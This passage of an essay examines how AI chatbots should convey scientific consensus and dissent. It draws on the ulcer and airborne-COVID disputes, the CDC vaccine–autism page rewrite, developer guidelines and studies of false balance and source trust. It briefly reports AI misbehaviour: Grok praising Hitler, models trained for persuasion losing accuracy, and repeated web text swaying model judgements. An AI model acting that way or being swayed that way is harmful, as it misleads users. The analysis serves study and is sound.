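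Campaigns of this kind imitate the signs of a genuine dispute. A petition against climate policy, first circulated in 1998, eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures from Americans with degrees in science, engineering or medicine, but very few of them studied the climate. For comparison, Anderson cites a 2004 survey of research papers on climate change. It found that 75% of the papers accepted that humans were warming the planet, 25% took no position and none disagreed.

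Could a rule pick out harmful dissent? Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed one in 2015. They argued that dissent harms science itself when researchers waste time answering baseless objections or soften their conclusions to avoid attack. On their account, dissent from a hypothesis does this kind of harm if it meets four conditions at once:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
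- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
- It guards against losses to producers, such as the cost of needless regulation, at the expense of risks to the public.
- The producers and the members of the public who bear those risks are largely different people.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann replied, most fully in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), that no such rule is reliable. Scientists disagree about which standards apply and when someone has broken them. Deciding which risks are acceptable takes a value judgement, so reasonable people will apply the rule differently. In 2020, for instance, both closing schools and keeping them open put members of the public at risk, and neither side consisted mainly of producers. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also doubted that targeting dissenters would help, because people often reject scientific advice out of distrust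 or because they don't share the values behind a policy.

The objection is strong against using the rule to silence or defund anyone, but describing a dispute requires less information. A model doesn't have to determine whether a view is harmful or its supporters are sincere to report how many relevant experts hold it and whether they reached it independently. Funding is still worth mentioning when it explains why a view gets so much publicity.

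### Dissenters who turned out to be right

In Perth in 1982, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee physician Barry Marshall grew a spiral bacterium from the stomachs of patients with inflammation and ulcers. Most specialists blamed ulcers on excess acid and doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach. The organizers of an Australian gastroenterology meeting rejected the pair's report in 1983. The next year Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

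The famous experiment was weak evidence because it had one subject and no control. Better evidence came from laboratories in Britain and the Netherlands, which soon found the same bacterium in their own patients. Marshall and Warren also made the testable prediction that killing the bacterium would stop ulcers from coming back. In a trial they published in 1988, ulcers returned in 84% of patients who still carried it and in 21% of those who had lost it. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and the two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

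The dispute over how COVID-19 spreads moved faster. On 28 March 2020, WHO told the public that the disease was not airborne and spread mainly through droplets that soon fall to the ground. That July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, asking health agencies to take airborne spread seriously. They could point to the physics of exhaled particles and to outbreaks that were hard to explain by droplets alone. After one choir rehearsal in Washington State, 53 of the 61 people who attended had confirmed or probable cases. Within days of the appeal, WHO accepted that it couldn't rule out airborne spread in crowded indoor spaces, and in 2021 it listed inhaling infectious particles among the ways people catch the virus.

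The table compares the signs available at the time with those for the claim that vaccines cause autism.

| Sign | Bacteria and ulcers, mid-1980s | Airborne COVID-19, July 2020 | Vaccines and autism, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant expertise | A pathologist and a trainee physician | Strong on airborne particles, thinner on infection control | Very little among researchers in the field |
| Numbers | Few, but growing | Hundreds, from many countries | Almost no relevant experts |
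| Independent evidence | Several laboratories found the bacterium | Physics and outbreak studies agreed | Large studies in several countries found no link |
| Interests | Makers of acid-reducing drugs had more to lose than the dissenters had to gain | Little obvious financial stake | Lawyers preparing to sue vaccine makers had paid the lead author of the 1998 paper |
| Response to criticism | New experiments | Detailed replies and new evidence | Blame moved from one vaccine to a preservative, then to the number of vaccines |

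An outsider who judged the ulcer dispute by the number and seniority of the scientists on each side would have been misled. Independent evidence and the response to criticism were better guides, and an outsider could have seen both by the mid-1980s. At that point, Marshall's view was fairly described as a minority position with early support. His dissent would also have passed Biddle and Leuschner's rule because, although his self-experiment broke scientific standards, he wasn't protecting producers at the public's expense.

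The airborne case is harder because the two sides disagreed about whose expertise was relevant. Infection-control doctors knew hospitals and outbreaks, and they pointed out that COVID-19 seemed to spread less readily than measles, which is airborne. Aerosol scientists knew how particles move, and they objected that medical guidance assumed that particles larger than 5 micrometres drop quickly, when much larger ones can float. An outsider who counted only the infection-control doctors would have seen a consensus instead of a contested question. It was sensible to count both groups, since how particles travel is partly a matter of physics.

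This case also shows the danger of using official guidance as a fixed standard, because guidance can change. Efstratiou and colleagues compared abstracts with the guidance in force when they sorted them, after it had changed. A preprint from spring 2020 that argued for airborne spread would have contradicted WHO guidance when it appeared, but their study would have counted it as agreeing with guidance.

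People remember these two disputes because the dissenters won, and forget most dissenters who lost. Suppose 1% of dissenting claims are right, and good signs accompany 80% of the right ones but 10% of the wrong ones. A claim with good signs would then have about a 7% chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but they show how good signs can make a claim much more worth investigating even though it is probably wrong.

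### Official bodies as a stand-in for consensus

Looking up an official report is much quicker than checking hundreds of experts, and Anderson recommends reports by bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences as evidence of a consensus. But Miller cites the historian John Beatty, who says leading geneticists hid major disagreements about how much radiation was safe when they drafted the Academy's 1956 consensus report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. They feared that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

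The CDC's page on vaccines and autism misleads in the opposite direction, by suggesting doubt where experts have little. Demasi's *CDC Quietly Rewrites Its Vaccine–Autism Guidance*, which favours the change, reports that in the rewrite the agency accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. The agency kept the old heading, which states that vaccines do not cause autism, but said it did so only because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. A model that retrieved only the heading would report the opposite of one that retrieved only the text.

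The CDC justified the rewrite by citing the Data Quality Act, a law on the accuracy of federal information, rather than a new finding. The agency required studies to rule out any possibility of a link to autism. No vaccine could meet that standard, because studies can show that any effect must be very small but can't rule out every possible effect. Breakfast cereal would fail the same test.

The CDC still reports strong evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has no association with autism. For some vaccines given in the first year of life, it cites reviews that called the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link, including a 2012 report by the Institute of Medicine. Researchers have done fewer direct studies of some of these vaccines, but that doesn't mean experts are divided about them, and other research bears on the question. The CDC's old page cited a 2013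 study by the agency, according to Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026). That study found that children with and without autism had received similar amounts of the substances that provoke an immune response from all their vaccines up to the age of two.

Scientific bodies rejected the new wording. The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that researchers in seven countries had carried out more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, involving over 5.6 million people, and had found no link. WHO restated its position in December that there is no link. These replies carry weight because many teams in different countries did the underlying research, and most of them don't answer to the same government.

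The new wording was still on the site in July 2026. Warrior Mom's *The Vaccine–Autism Debate Has Officially Reopened at the Federal Level*, a blog post supporting the change, quotes it from a version updated that month. C0RI0LANUS (2026), in *CDC Website Updated with Vaccines-Autism Claim*, a forum post opposing the change, linked to the page on 25 July. Each is a weak source alone, but the two writers take opposite sides and are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The CDC also announced on the page that the health department would investigate the causes of autism.

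In November 2025, an outsider could have noticed three warning signs: the CDC had changed its conclusion without a new study, its former chief medical officer said its scientists had played no part, and comparable bodies elsewhere disagreed. The CDC's outside committee on vaccines would have been a poor cross-check, because the health secretary had replaced all 17 of its members in June 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge found that only about six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful expertise in vaccines, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, an article in Your Local Epidemiologist, a newsletter critical of the administration. The ruling was preliminary, but anyone could have checked the members' expertise by looking up their published work.

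## How much room should an answer give to dissent?

Suppose 98 of every 100 relevant experts accept a claim and two reject it. A 300-word answer that gave each side space in proportion would leave the dissenters six words, too few to explain their view. Giving both sides equal space would be false balance, and leaving out the dissent would fail a reader who asked about it. Wikipedia's editors, AI developers and the US government have written rules relevant to this choice, and psychologists have tested how readers respond to some of the options.

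### The written rules

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to represent all significant views "in proportion to the prominence of each viewpoint" in reliable published sources. A view's popularity with the public or with editors doesn't count. An editor should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works, and to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. General articles leave out views with almost no support, so the article on the Earth doesn't present the flat-Earth theory as an alternative. A separate guideline allows articles about fringe theories that independent sources have discussed, provided the articles make clear how the mainstream regards those theories.

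Wikipedia can leave a fringe view out of one article and describe it at length in another. A chatbot can similarly use the user's question to decide how much to say about a fringe view. An answer to "Do vaccines cause autism?" has to describe the fringe claim and explain why researchers reject it, but an answer about how vaccines work doesn't need to mention autism.

Two of Wikipedia's other rules would suit a chatbot. Editors who write that most scientists hold a view need a reliable source that directly says so, and can't count papers themselves. They should also state undisputed facts as facts, without "scientists believe" in front. Editors settle arguments over how to apply such rules on public discussion pages, where anyone can see who objected and which sources they cited.

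OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In early 2025 the relevant section was headed "Assume an objective point of view", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. That year's wording asked models to describe significant views fairly, especially those with support from reliable sources, and to give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This is close to Wikipedia's rule, but a view's acceptance can lag behind the evidence for it, as happened in the mid-1980s with the view that bacteria cause ulcers.

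OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It cut most of the detailed guidance on style but kept the requirement to approach questions objectively, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't otherwise slant its answer toward what they seem to want to hear. Under what is in effect a rule against sycophancy, users can ask for the best case that vaccines cause autism, but those who merely sound suspicious of vaccines should get the same answer as everyone else. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports.

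OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that when a subject divides people by politics, culture or ideology, ChatGPT should show them several perspectives instead of settling on one. The difficulty is deciding which questions this applies to. Vaccines are a political topic in the United States, but whether they cause autism is a factual question with a known answer. A model that classified the question by its topic would present several perspectives even though only one is correct.

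Anthropic draws this line more explicitly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long description of how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. It asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus" and to be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. Abortion would call for multiple perspectives because people disagree about its morality, and high-temperature superconductivity would because physicists disagree about its cause. The claim that vaccines cause autism wouldn't, however heated the politics, because the scientific consensus is that they don't.

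Other passages of the constitution discourage both kinds of error. Anthropic counts selective emphasis and misleading implication as deception, which would cover an answer that was accurate sentence by sentence but left readers thinking experts were split. It also describes deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice". And it wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where official scientific or government bodies disagree. That would allow Claude to reject the CDC's rewritten page, but also to reject a sound official report by mistake. Companies that build products on Claude can switch off the balanced treatment of controversial topics, for example to help students practise debating.

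Elon Musk's company xAI has published some of the system prompts for its chatbot, Grok. In 2025 the company told Grok not to avoid claims "which are politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated", as the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather recounts in Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*. Read literally, this rule is reasonable because it includes views based on evidence, regardless of whether anyone finds them offensive. But Grok was soon praising Hitler and making insinuations about Jewish people. Hausfather argues that text describing itself as politically incorrect often goes with racist and antisemitic views, so the phrase led the model to express them. xAI blamed other instructions, including one to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering. Either way, a rule that makes sense to a human editor can affect a model very differently.

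President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". That December, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts. It also told them to collect documents from developers, such as usage policies and technical descriptions of the model, and to make sure users could report bad answers.

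The order leaves open who decides which information is reliable. An agency that trusted the CDC's page on vaccines could call the evidence contradictory and fault a model for saying flatly that vaccines don't cause autism, while another agency could fault a model for hedging. The order formally covers only government purchases, but Fortune (2025) described developers across the industry as being forced to deal with its requirements, at a time when complaints of bias had become a business risk.

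| Rules | What gets a view included | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Significant support in reliable sources | Volunteer editors, in public |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Acceptance and evidence (2025 wording), or an explicit request | The model, as OpenAI trained it |
| Claude's constitution | No consensus on the facts or the morals, or a request for that side's case | Claude, even against official bodies |
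| xAI's 2025 prompt | Good evidence, however unpopular the view | Grok |
| US executive order | Reliable information that is incomplete or contradictory | The developer, then the agency that buys the model |

The developers' rules are sensible for a model that already knows where experts stand. They help much less when it doesn't, because the model has to recognise that experts lack a consensus before it can apply a rule for such cases. A Wikipedia reader can look up how the editors reached their judgement, whereas a chatbot's user sees only the result.

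Tests of political fairness don't fill this gap. In late 2025 Anthropic rated several models for even-handedness, and Fortune reported scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Developers have since replaced these models. The scores measured whether a model treated requests from opposite political sides equally well, not whether it gave a factual claim the weight it deserves. Anthropic also wants models to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise. A model could do that for people who blame vaccines for autism and still mislead its user about how many scientists agree with them.

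### What readers conclude from numbers and reasons

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler tested whether telling readers how many experts take each side protects them from false balance. Participants read about some issues on which a panel of experts nearly all agreed and others on which the panel was divided. One group saw only a count of all the experts on each side. A second group also saw a comment from one expert on each side.

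Although both groups had the numbers, readers who also saw the comments thought the experts agreed less overall, and their ratings distinguished less clearly between the lopsided issues and the divided ones. On issues where agreement was strong, they were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. A likely reason is that a comment is easier to picture than a count, and readers saw one comment from each side.

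Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, tested the opposite remedy, which is to add a weight-of-evidence statement to a balanced text, telling readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. Across three experiments, participants read arguments for and against human-caused climate change. Presenting the two sides as equals lowered their estimates of how many scientists accept that humans are the cause. Adding the statement made this drop smaller.

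The two studies are compatible. A balanced text improves when it also states the consensus, but adding a balanced pair of comments makes a clear count less effective. A model that writes four sentences for each side and then adds that 97% of scientists favour the first would do better than one that left out the figure, but worse than one that did not give the sides equal room.

Telling people about a scientific consensus changes how much agreement they think there is among experts far more than it changes their own beliefs about the subject. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments that told people about the consensus on climate change, genetically modified food or vaccines. The effect on perceived agreement was 0.55 standard deviations, and the effect on people's own factual beliefs was 0.12. If the answers follow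 a bell curve, the average person who saw the message perceived more agreement than about 71% of those who didn't, and held factual beliefs closer to the consensus than about 55% of them. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

A later experiment found the same pattern with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. Telling them about the consensus on climate change corrected their perception of it by 0.47 standard deviations and changed their own beliefs about the climate by 0.1 or less. The first number is more relevant to a chatbot, because its task includes telling users what experts think but not persuading them.

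A small average effect can still matter. Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed Czech doctors and found that about 90% trusted the vaccines, while members of the public typically guessed that about half did. The researchers told a random selection of people the true figure, and vaccination in that group rose by about four percentage points and stayed higher for months. The message worked because people had underestimated the agreement, so it would do little for readers who already know what experts think.

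Readers also want to know why experts disagree, and they supply their own reason if the answer doesn't give one. Dieckmann and colleagues (2017), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked Americans to explain disputes over 56 forecasts from seven fields. People who had little education or said they knew little about the topic were the most likely to blame incompetent experts. Those who said they knew more tended to blame financial or ideological bias. Only the more educated and cognitively able tended to attribute the disputes to the complexity and randomness of the world.

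Most of the causes that Deroover and colleagues listed involve neither incompetence nor bias, so many of these readers were probably wrong about at least some of the disputes. A chatbot that reports only a 60–40 split may leave them thinking that 40% of the experts are incompetent or biased. Explaining why the experts disagree might prevent this, but the study only surveyed what people assume, so it can't show that an explanation would change their minds.

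Experiments with chatbots offer some evidence that reasons change minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. In a 2025 follow-up, *Just the facts*, the same team varied the model's instructions to find out what produced the effect. The effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade without facts or evidence.

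But evidence also persuades when it is wrong. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded best when they filled their answers with factual claims. The training methods and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and this loss of accuracy didn't make readers correspondingly harder to persuade.

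Numbers therefore seem to correct readers' beliefs about what experts think, while reasons can change readers' own views on the question, in either direction. Combining the two doesn't always help. Koehler's readers did worse with a count and two opposing comments than with the count alone, although the comments argued for each side and didn't explain why the sides differ. None of these experiments compared a count alone with a count plus a neutral explanation of the dispute, and the chatbot studies measured persuasion, not whether people came away with an accurate idea of what experts think.

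### Three positions on presentation

Some people think an answer should lead with the consensus, because most readers can't judge the evidence themselves and agreement among experts who have worked independently is the best guide they have. A search engine returns many pages and lets people choose one that suits them, while a language model usually offers a single best answer. Hausfather argues that language models could therefore return expertise to the centre of public discussion and give people more of a shared reality. The experiments also support leading with the consensus, because readers form a more accurate picture of expert opinion when it isn't presented alongside one advocate from each side.

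Critics object that leading with the expert consensus asks people to defer to authority. Readers who learn only what experts think can't tell when the experts are wrong, as they were about ulcers. The objection has more force for chatbots than for encyclopedias because one model may answer the same question for millions of people and make the same mistake each time. Anthropic also worries that a model talking with so many people could make their views more alike. However, an answer can lead with the consensus and still explain the evidence for it. A doctor who says "antibiotics won't help because this is viral" leads with the conclusion without asking for blind trust.

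Another view is that a model should present the evidence and let readers weigh it. People who know the reasons can apply them to their own case, notice when new findings change the conclusion and catch the model's mistakes. This approach also treats readers as capable adults. Costello's results give this view some support, since even people committed to a conspiracy theory responded to specific evidence against it.

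Most readers don't have the skill to weigh evidence. They may not know that one large randomised trial should usually count for more than ten small surveys, or that a study they have never heard of contradicts the one in front of them. The model has also done some of the weighing already by choosing three studies out of three hundred. If it chose badly, readers who carefully assess what they see will reach the wrong conclusion and feel that they reached it on their own. Leaving readers to weigh the evidence works best when the evidence is short and easy to follow. For example, anyone can understand that autism diagnoses kept rising after manufacturers took thiomersal out of childhood vaccines.

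The remaining option is to report how expert opinion is divided without endorsing a view. "About 70% of specialists think so" is a claim about what specialists believe, so researchers can check it with a survey, and it stays true even if the 70% are mistaken. This approach works for both settled and contested questions, because readers can tell a 98 to 2 split from a 55 to 45 one. It also keeps a private company from appearing to rule on scientific controversies, which may appeal to developers who face complaints of bias from both sides.

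On a settled question, saying what "most scientists believe" is evasive. "Most scientists believe that vaccines don't cause autism" is true, but it makes a well-tested finding sound like a popular opinion. Wikipedia's rule about stating facts as facts exists to prevent this, and a model that used the wording to stay out of trouble would be guilty of what Anthropic calls epistemic cowardice. Also, nobody has surveyed the experts on most questions, so the model would often have to estimate the share who agree, and an invented figure would be worse than "most".

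### One question answered three ways

One of the claims that Capraro and colleagues put to their panel was that heavy phone use can become an addiction for teenagers. Here is how an answer about that claim might read under each approach.

| Approach | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Lead with the consensus | Probably. Most researchers think heavy use can cause a behavioural addiction, although the evidence is still preliminary. |
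| Present the evidence | Studies have found a link between heavy phone use and signs of addiction, but there are almost no experiments. The phone may cause the problem, or teenagers who are already struggling may turn to it more. |
| Report the expert distribution | In a 2025 survey of researchers, 72% thought this was probably true, 14% thought it was probably false and 14% didn't know. |

The first answer is clear, but it leads with a consensus that may not exist. A majority of 72% in a panel that several prominent sceptics didn't join is some way short of the great majority of relevant experts. The second would help a parent understand the problem but wouldn't tell her that most of the panel leaned towards yes. The third would tell her how the panel split but not why, and going by Dieckmann's findings, she might well put the disagreement down to bias or incompetence.

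A better answer would borrow from all three. It might say that most researchers in one survey thought heavy use could become an addiction, but that the panel may not represent the field and hardly any experiments have tested the idea. It could add that some researchers question whether "addiction" is the right word, and that parents can meanwhile look for practical signs, such as a teenager repeatedly losing sleep to the phone and being unable to cut down. That answer takes about 80 words and gives a good share of them to the doubters, which is fair because their doubts concern real gaps in the evidence.

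The same mixture would be wrong for the question of whether vaccines cause autism. The answer should begin with "no" and then give the strongest evidence in a sentence or two. If the user mentions the claim's supporters, or has probably come across them, the answer should explain where the claim came from and why researchers reject it. Koehler's results suggest that it shouldn't quote a supporter beside a scientist, even if it also reports how many experts hold each view.

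## Where could a model's sense of the consensus come from?

A chatbot's account of who believes what has to come from its training or from documents supplied with the question, because it can't poll specialists before it answers. It can get this information in five main ways, and each can mislead.

| Route | What a model could learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How often a claim appears in training text | Which answer is usual | Some groups write far more than their share |
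| Signs of source quality | Whose claims tend to hold up | Good sources are sometimes wrong, and bad ones can copy their style |
| Explicit statements about agreement | The expert distribution itself | They go out of date, and interested parties write them too |
| Later training on rated answers | How firmly to state things | Raters may not know what experts think |
| Retrieved documents | Recent findings and surveys | Search results aren't a sample of experts |

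### How often a claim appears

A model that learns to predict text learns which statements usually follow a question, so it is more likely to give common answers than rare ones. This works well when most people writing about a subject are experts or are repeating experts, but it fails when a small group writes a lot. Suppose 98 specialists each publish one page accepting a claim, while two dissenters' objections each appear on 49 pages through blogs and reposts. The pages are then split evenly, although the experts are split 98 to 2. The tweets about COVID-19 vaccines that Efstratiou and colleagues collected came close to this pattern.

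Experts also stop writing about questions once they are settled. Journals have no reason to publish a paper reporting that the Earth is round, but people who think it is flat keep writing about it.

Developers change these proportions before training starts. They filter out pages that score badly on automatic measures of quality, and often show a model trusted collections such as Wikipedia several times. Context also helps, because many pages that mention a link between vaccines and autism do so to reject it, and a model can learn that a rejection usually follows.

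Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours correct answers when wrong ones are equally common. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with an error. He measured how much probability the models gave to the correct solution rather than to possible errors. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 59%, and smaller models did not favour the correct solution. When every error of a given type followed the same false rule, no model favoured the correct solution, with scores from about 44% to 49%.

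Fringe claims look more like the second kind of error. People who blame vaccines for autism repeat the same mistake, with a connected story to support it. If Krestnikov's result holds for large models, training won't remove a claim like that just because it is false, and the model will need some other clue. It is far from certain that the result does hold, because the models were tiny, the work is a single author's preprint, and with one of his false rules the models did shift somewhat toward the truth. He has also withdrawn part of an earlier version, after finding that his original measure rewarded models for spreading their probability over many different errors.

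### Remembering the second account

ElephantBench (Pan, Lu and colleagues, *Blind Men and the Elephant*, August 2026) tests how much a model remembers when its sources disagree. The researchers built it from web pages that a standard quality filter would have discarded, because rare facts are a harder test of memory. A language model compared the pages and flagged pairs that gave different answers to the same question, such as 26 and 27 August 1910 for Mother Teresa's date of birth. Another model wrote the questions. The researchers kept a question only if a web search found independent support for both answers and human reviewers approved it. After they removed duplicates, 1,094 of 8,254 candidates remained.

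The test is closed-book, so models have no documents or web search to help them. The instructions asked them to give every value they recalled from reputable sources and to mention that the sources disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then put each answer into one of three groups:

- Complete recall: the answer gives all the verified accounts and nothing wrong.
- Partial recall: it gives at least one account but not all of them, and nothing wrong.
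- Failed recall: it gives none of them, or includes a wrong answer.

Human annotators who checked the answers of four models agreed with these grades 90–93% of the time. The table shows seven of the 32 models.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
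| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Even the best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on only 52.4% of the questions. Nearly all its other answers gave only one. The larger of the two Qwen models was more likely to remember the fact at all, but it also gave many more answers with only one account. The leading models would have scored about 97% on a test that accepted either account.

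Reasoning before answering often helped, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete recall by 14 percentage points, but it could also make small models' answers worse. When asked when Frederick Douglass was born, the smallest Qwen model answered 1818, with a note that some sources suggest 1817. With reasoning switched on, its answer was that biographies and official records "consistently confirm" 1818. This is a small example of a model overstating consensus even though it evidently had the other date in its memory.

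Pan and colleagues also counted the documents that supported each account in a public collection of training text. When the more common account had more support, models failed less often but mostly gave that account alone. An increase of one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) in its support went with 10 percentage points fewer failures and 14 points more partial answers. The same increase for the rarer account went with 15 points more complete answers, which gave both accounts, and 15 points fewer partial ones. These are only correlations, and most developers don't disclose what their models trained on, so the models could have seen different amounts of support for each account.

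If the same pattern holds for scientific disputes, a model could easily fail to recall a minority position that specialists discuss in a few dozen papers, but recall fringe dissent from thousands of posts. ElephantBench can't show whether this happens, because nearly all its questions concern obscure facts such as prices, dates and vote counts. Models did fairly well on the few that resemble scientific questions, perhaps because those disagreements are well known. Of the 32 models, 30 gave both estimates of the 1918 flu's death toll (50 million and more than 100 million), and 23 recalled that some sources describe the Little Ice Age as global and others as regional.

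A "verified" account also needn't be true. No model gave both reported counts, 78 and 80, of the votes for a New Zealand marriage bill, but officials had corrected the tally, so a reader would have lost little by seeing only the final figure. The best answers about Mother Teresa explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th, so the two dates only appear to conflict. Because the test doesn't cover how much support each account has, a model could score perfectly and still misjudge how expert opinion is divided.

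### Learning which sources to believe

A model would depend less on frequency if training taught it to learn more from reliable sources. An early experiment suggests that this is possible. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) further trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on made-up aliases for famous people.

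1. In the first round, the model saw statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two meaningless tags. It also saw questions and answers about the aliases. Statements with the first tag always fitted those answers, so xyz turned out to have been a queen. Statements with the second tag never did.
2. In the second round, the model saw new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions or answers that could show which statements were right.
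3. The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model had absorbed the statements with the reliable tag better than those with the unreliable one.

The second round did not reward the model for treating the tags differently. The model had already learned in the first round which kind of statement was worth learning from, which is why the researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning. In real training text, a journal's name or an encyclopedia's style might serve as a tag.

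The effect was small and the data were artificial. On one test, the model did even better with a third tag that it had never seen, and the researchers couldn't explain why. In another version of the experiment, 95% of the statements with the reliable tag were true, and the model absorbed the false ones better than it absorbed true statements with the unreliable tag. A model that had learned to rely on the CDC in this way might also absorb the agency's rewritten page on vaccines.

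In this experiment, "reliable" also meant consistent with the rest of the training data, not necessarily true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model if they are widespread enough to seem well supported. A few hundred websites that cite and confirm one another would also look consistent.

Developers can also label sources themselves. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li put a fixed string in front of useful training documents, and the model then answered questions about those documents better. The useful documents were about subjects that the training data covered often, so the result shows that a label can affect what a model retains, but not that it can help a model tell true claims from false ones.

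### Statements about agreement and later training

Reviews, surveys and encyclopedias sometimes report how many experts hold a view, so a model doesn't have to infer it. Wikipedia should be especially useful, since its editors can write that most scientists agree only if a source directly states it. But surveys of experts are rare, and any that exists may be one document among thousands on the subject. ElephantBench suggests that a model could easily forget it.

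Statements about agreement also go out of date. Pages from March 2020 saying that COVID-19 was not airborne stayed on the web after WHO changed its position. Campaigners also write such statements, such as the petition against climate policy. Even a figure reported in good faith is easy to misread. A model might retain the fact that 94% of the smartphone panel agreed on a statement about an age limit, but not the content of the statement.

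Later training affects how a model uses what it has learned. Raters can see whether an answer is clear and confident, but unless they know the field, they can't easily tell whether it describes the experts' views correctly. They may therefore reward answers that match their own impression of those views. This risk is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about it.

The closest evidence concerns which sources a model favours. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that started from the same version of Meta's Llama. One was then trained to follow instructions in the usual way, and the other was trained on reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. The two had markedly different preferences among sources. Later training can therefore change whose claims a model favours, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ratings.

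### Choosing between retrieved documents

A search engine returns pages that match the query, and ten of them may be split evenly between two camps even if one camp has few experts. The model then has to determine how much weight to give each page.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models a yes-or-no question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, together with one web passage for each answer. The model's answer agreed with a passage more often when the passage's wording was close to the question's. Adding a sentence at the top saying that the text was about the question also increased agreement, while adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral made little difference or even reduced it.

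That result is now mainly of historical interest. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which developers have long since replaced. The researchers had also removed the web addresses, which left few clues to a source's reputation, and told the models to use only the passages, not anything learned about the question in training.

Later tests put the sources' names back in and found that they affected the models' choices. Khan and colleagues showed 12 models pairs of articles that said the same thing but named different outlets or journals. Several models had strong preferences, some of them sensible. A health paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons, but a computer vision paper with the same label won only 19%, which roughly tracks where the journal's expertise is relevant. Other preferences made no sense. For example, models treated an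 outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave its founding year or the number of years since. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly didn't work.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented facts and sources in *Whose Facts Win?* so that models couldn't know the answers or recognise the names. Each of 13 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had to choose between two tables that disagreed, for example about a fictional person's nationality. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. This preference would usually help, but it would also favour a government page that was wrong.

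The researchers then gave the social media side extra support in three ways and measured how far each moved the models from their original choice.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two different users, each with a copy of the table | 34 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30 |
| Two different users named above a single table | 6 |

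Showing the same table twice made every model favour the social media claim over the government's, even when both copies came from the same user. A second user's agreement had little effect unless the table appeared again. In Goldman's terms, the models gave far more weight to a repeated opinion, which added nothing, than to an extra witness, who might have added something. A web search on a popular fringe claim could easily return the same text on several sites.

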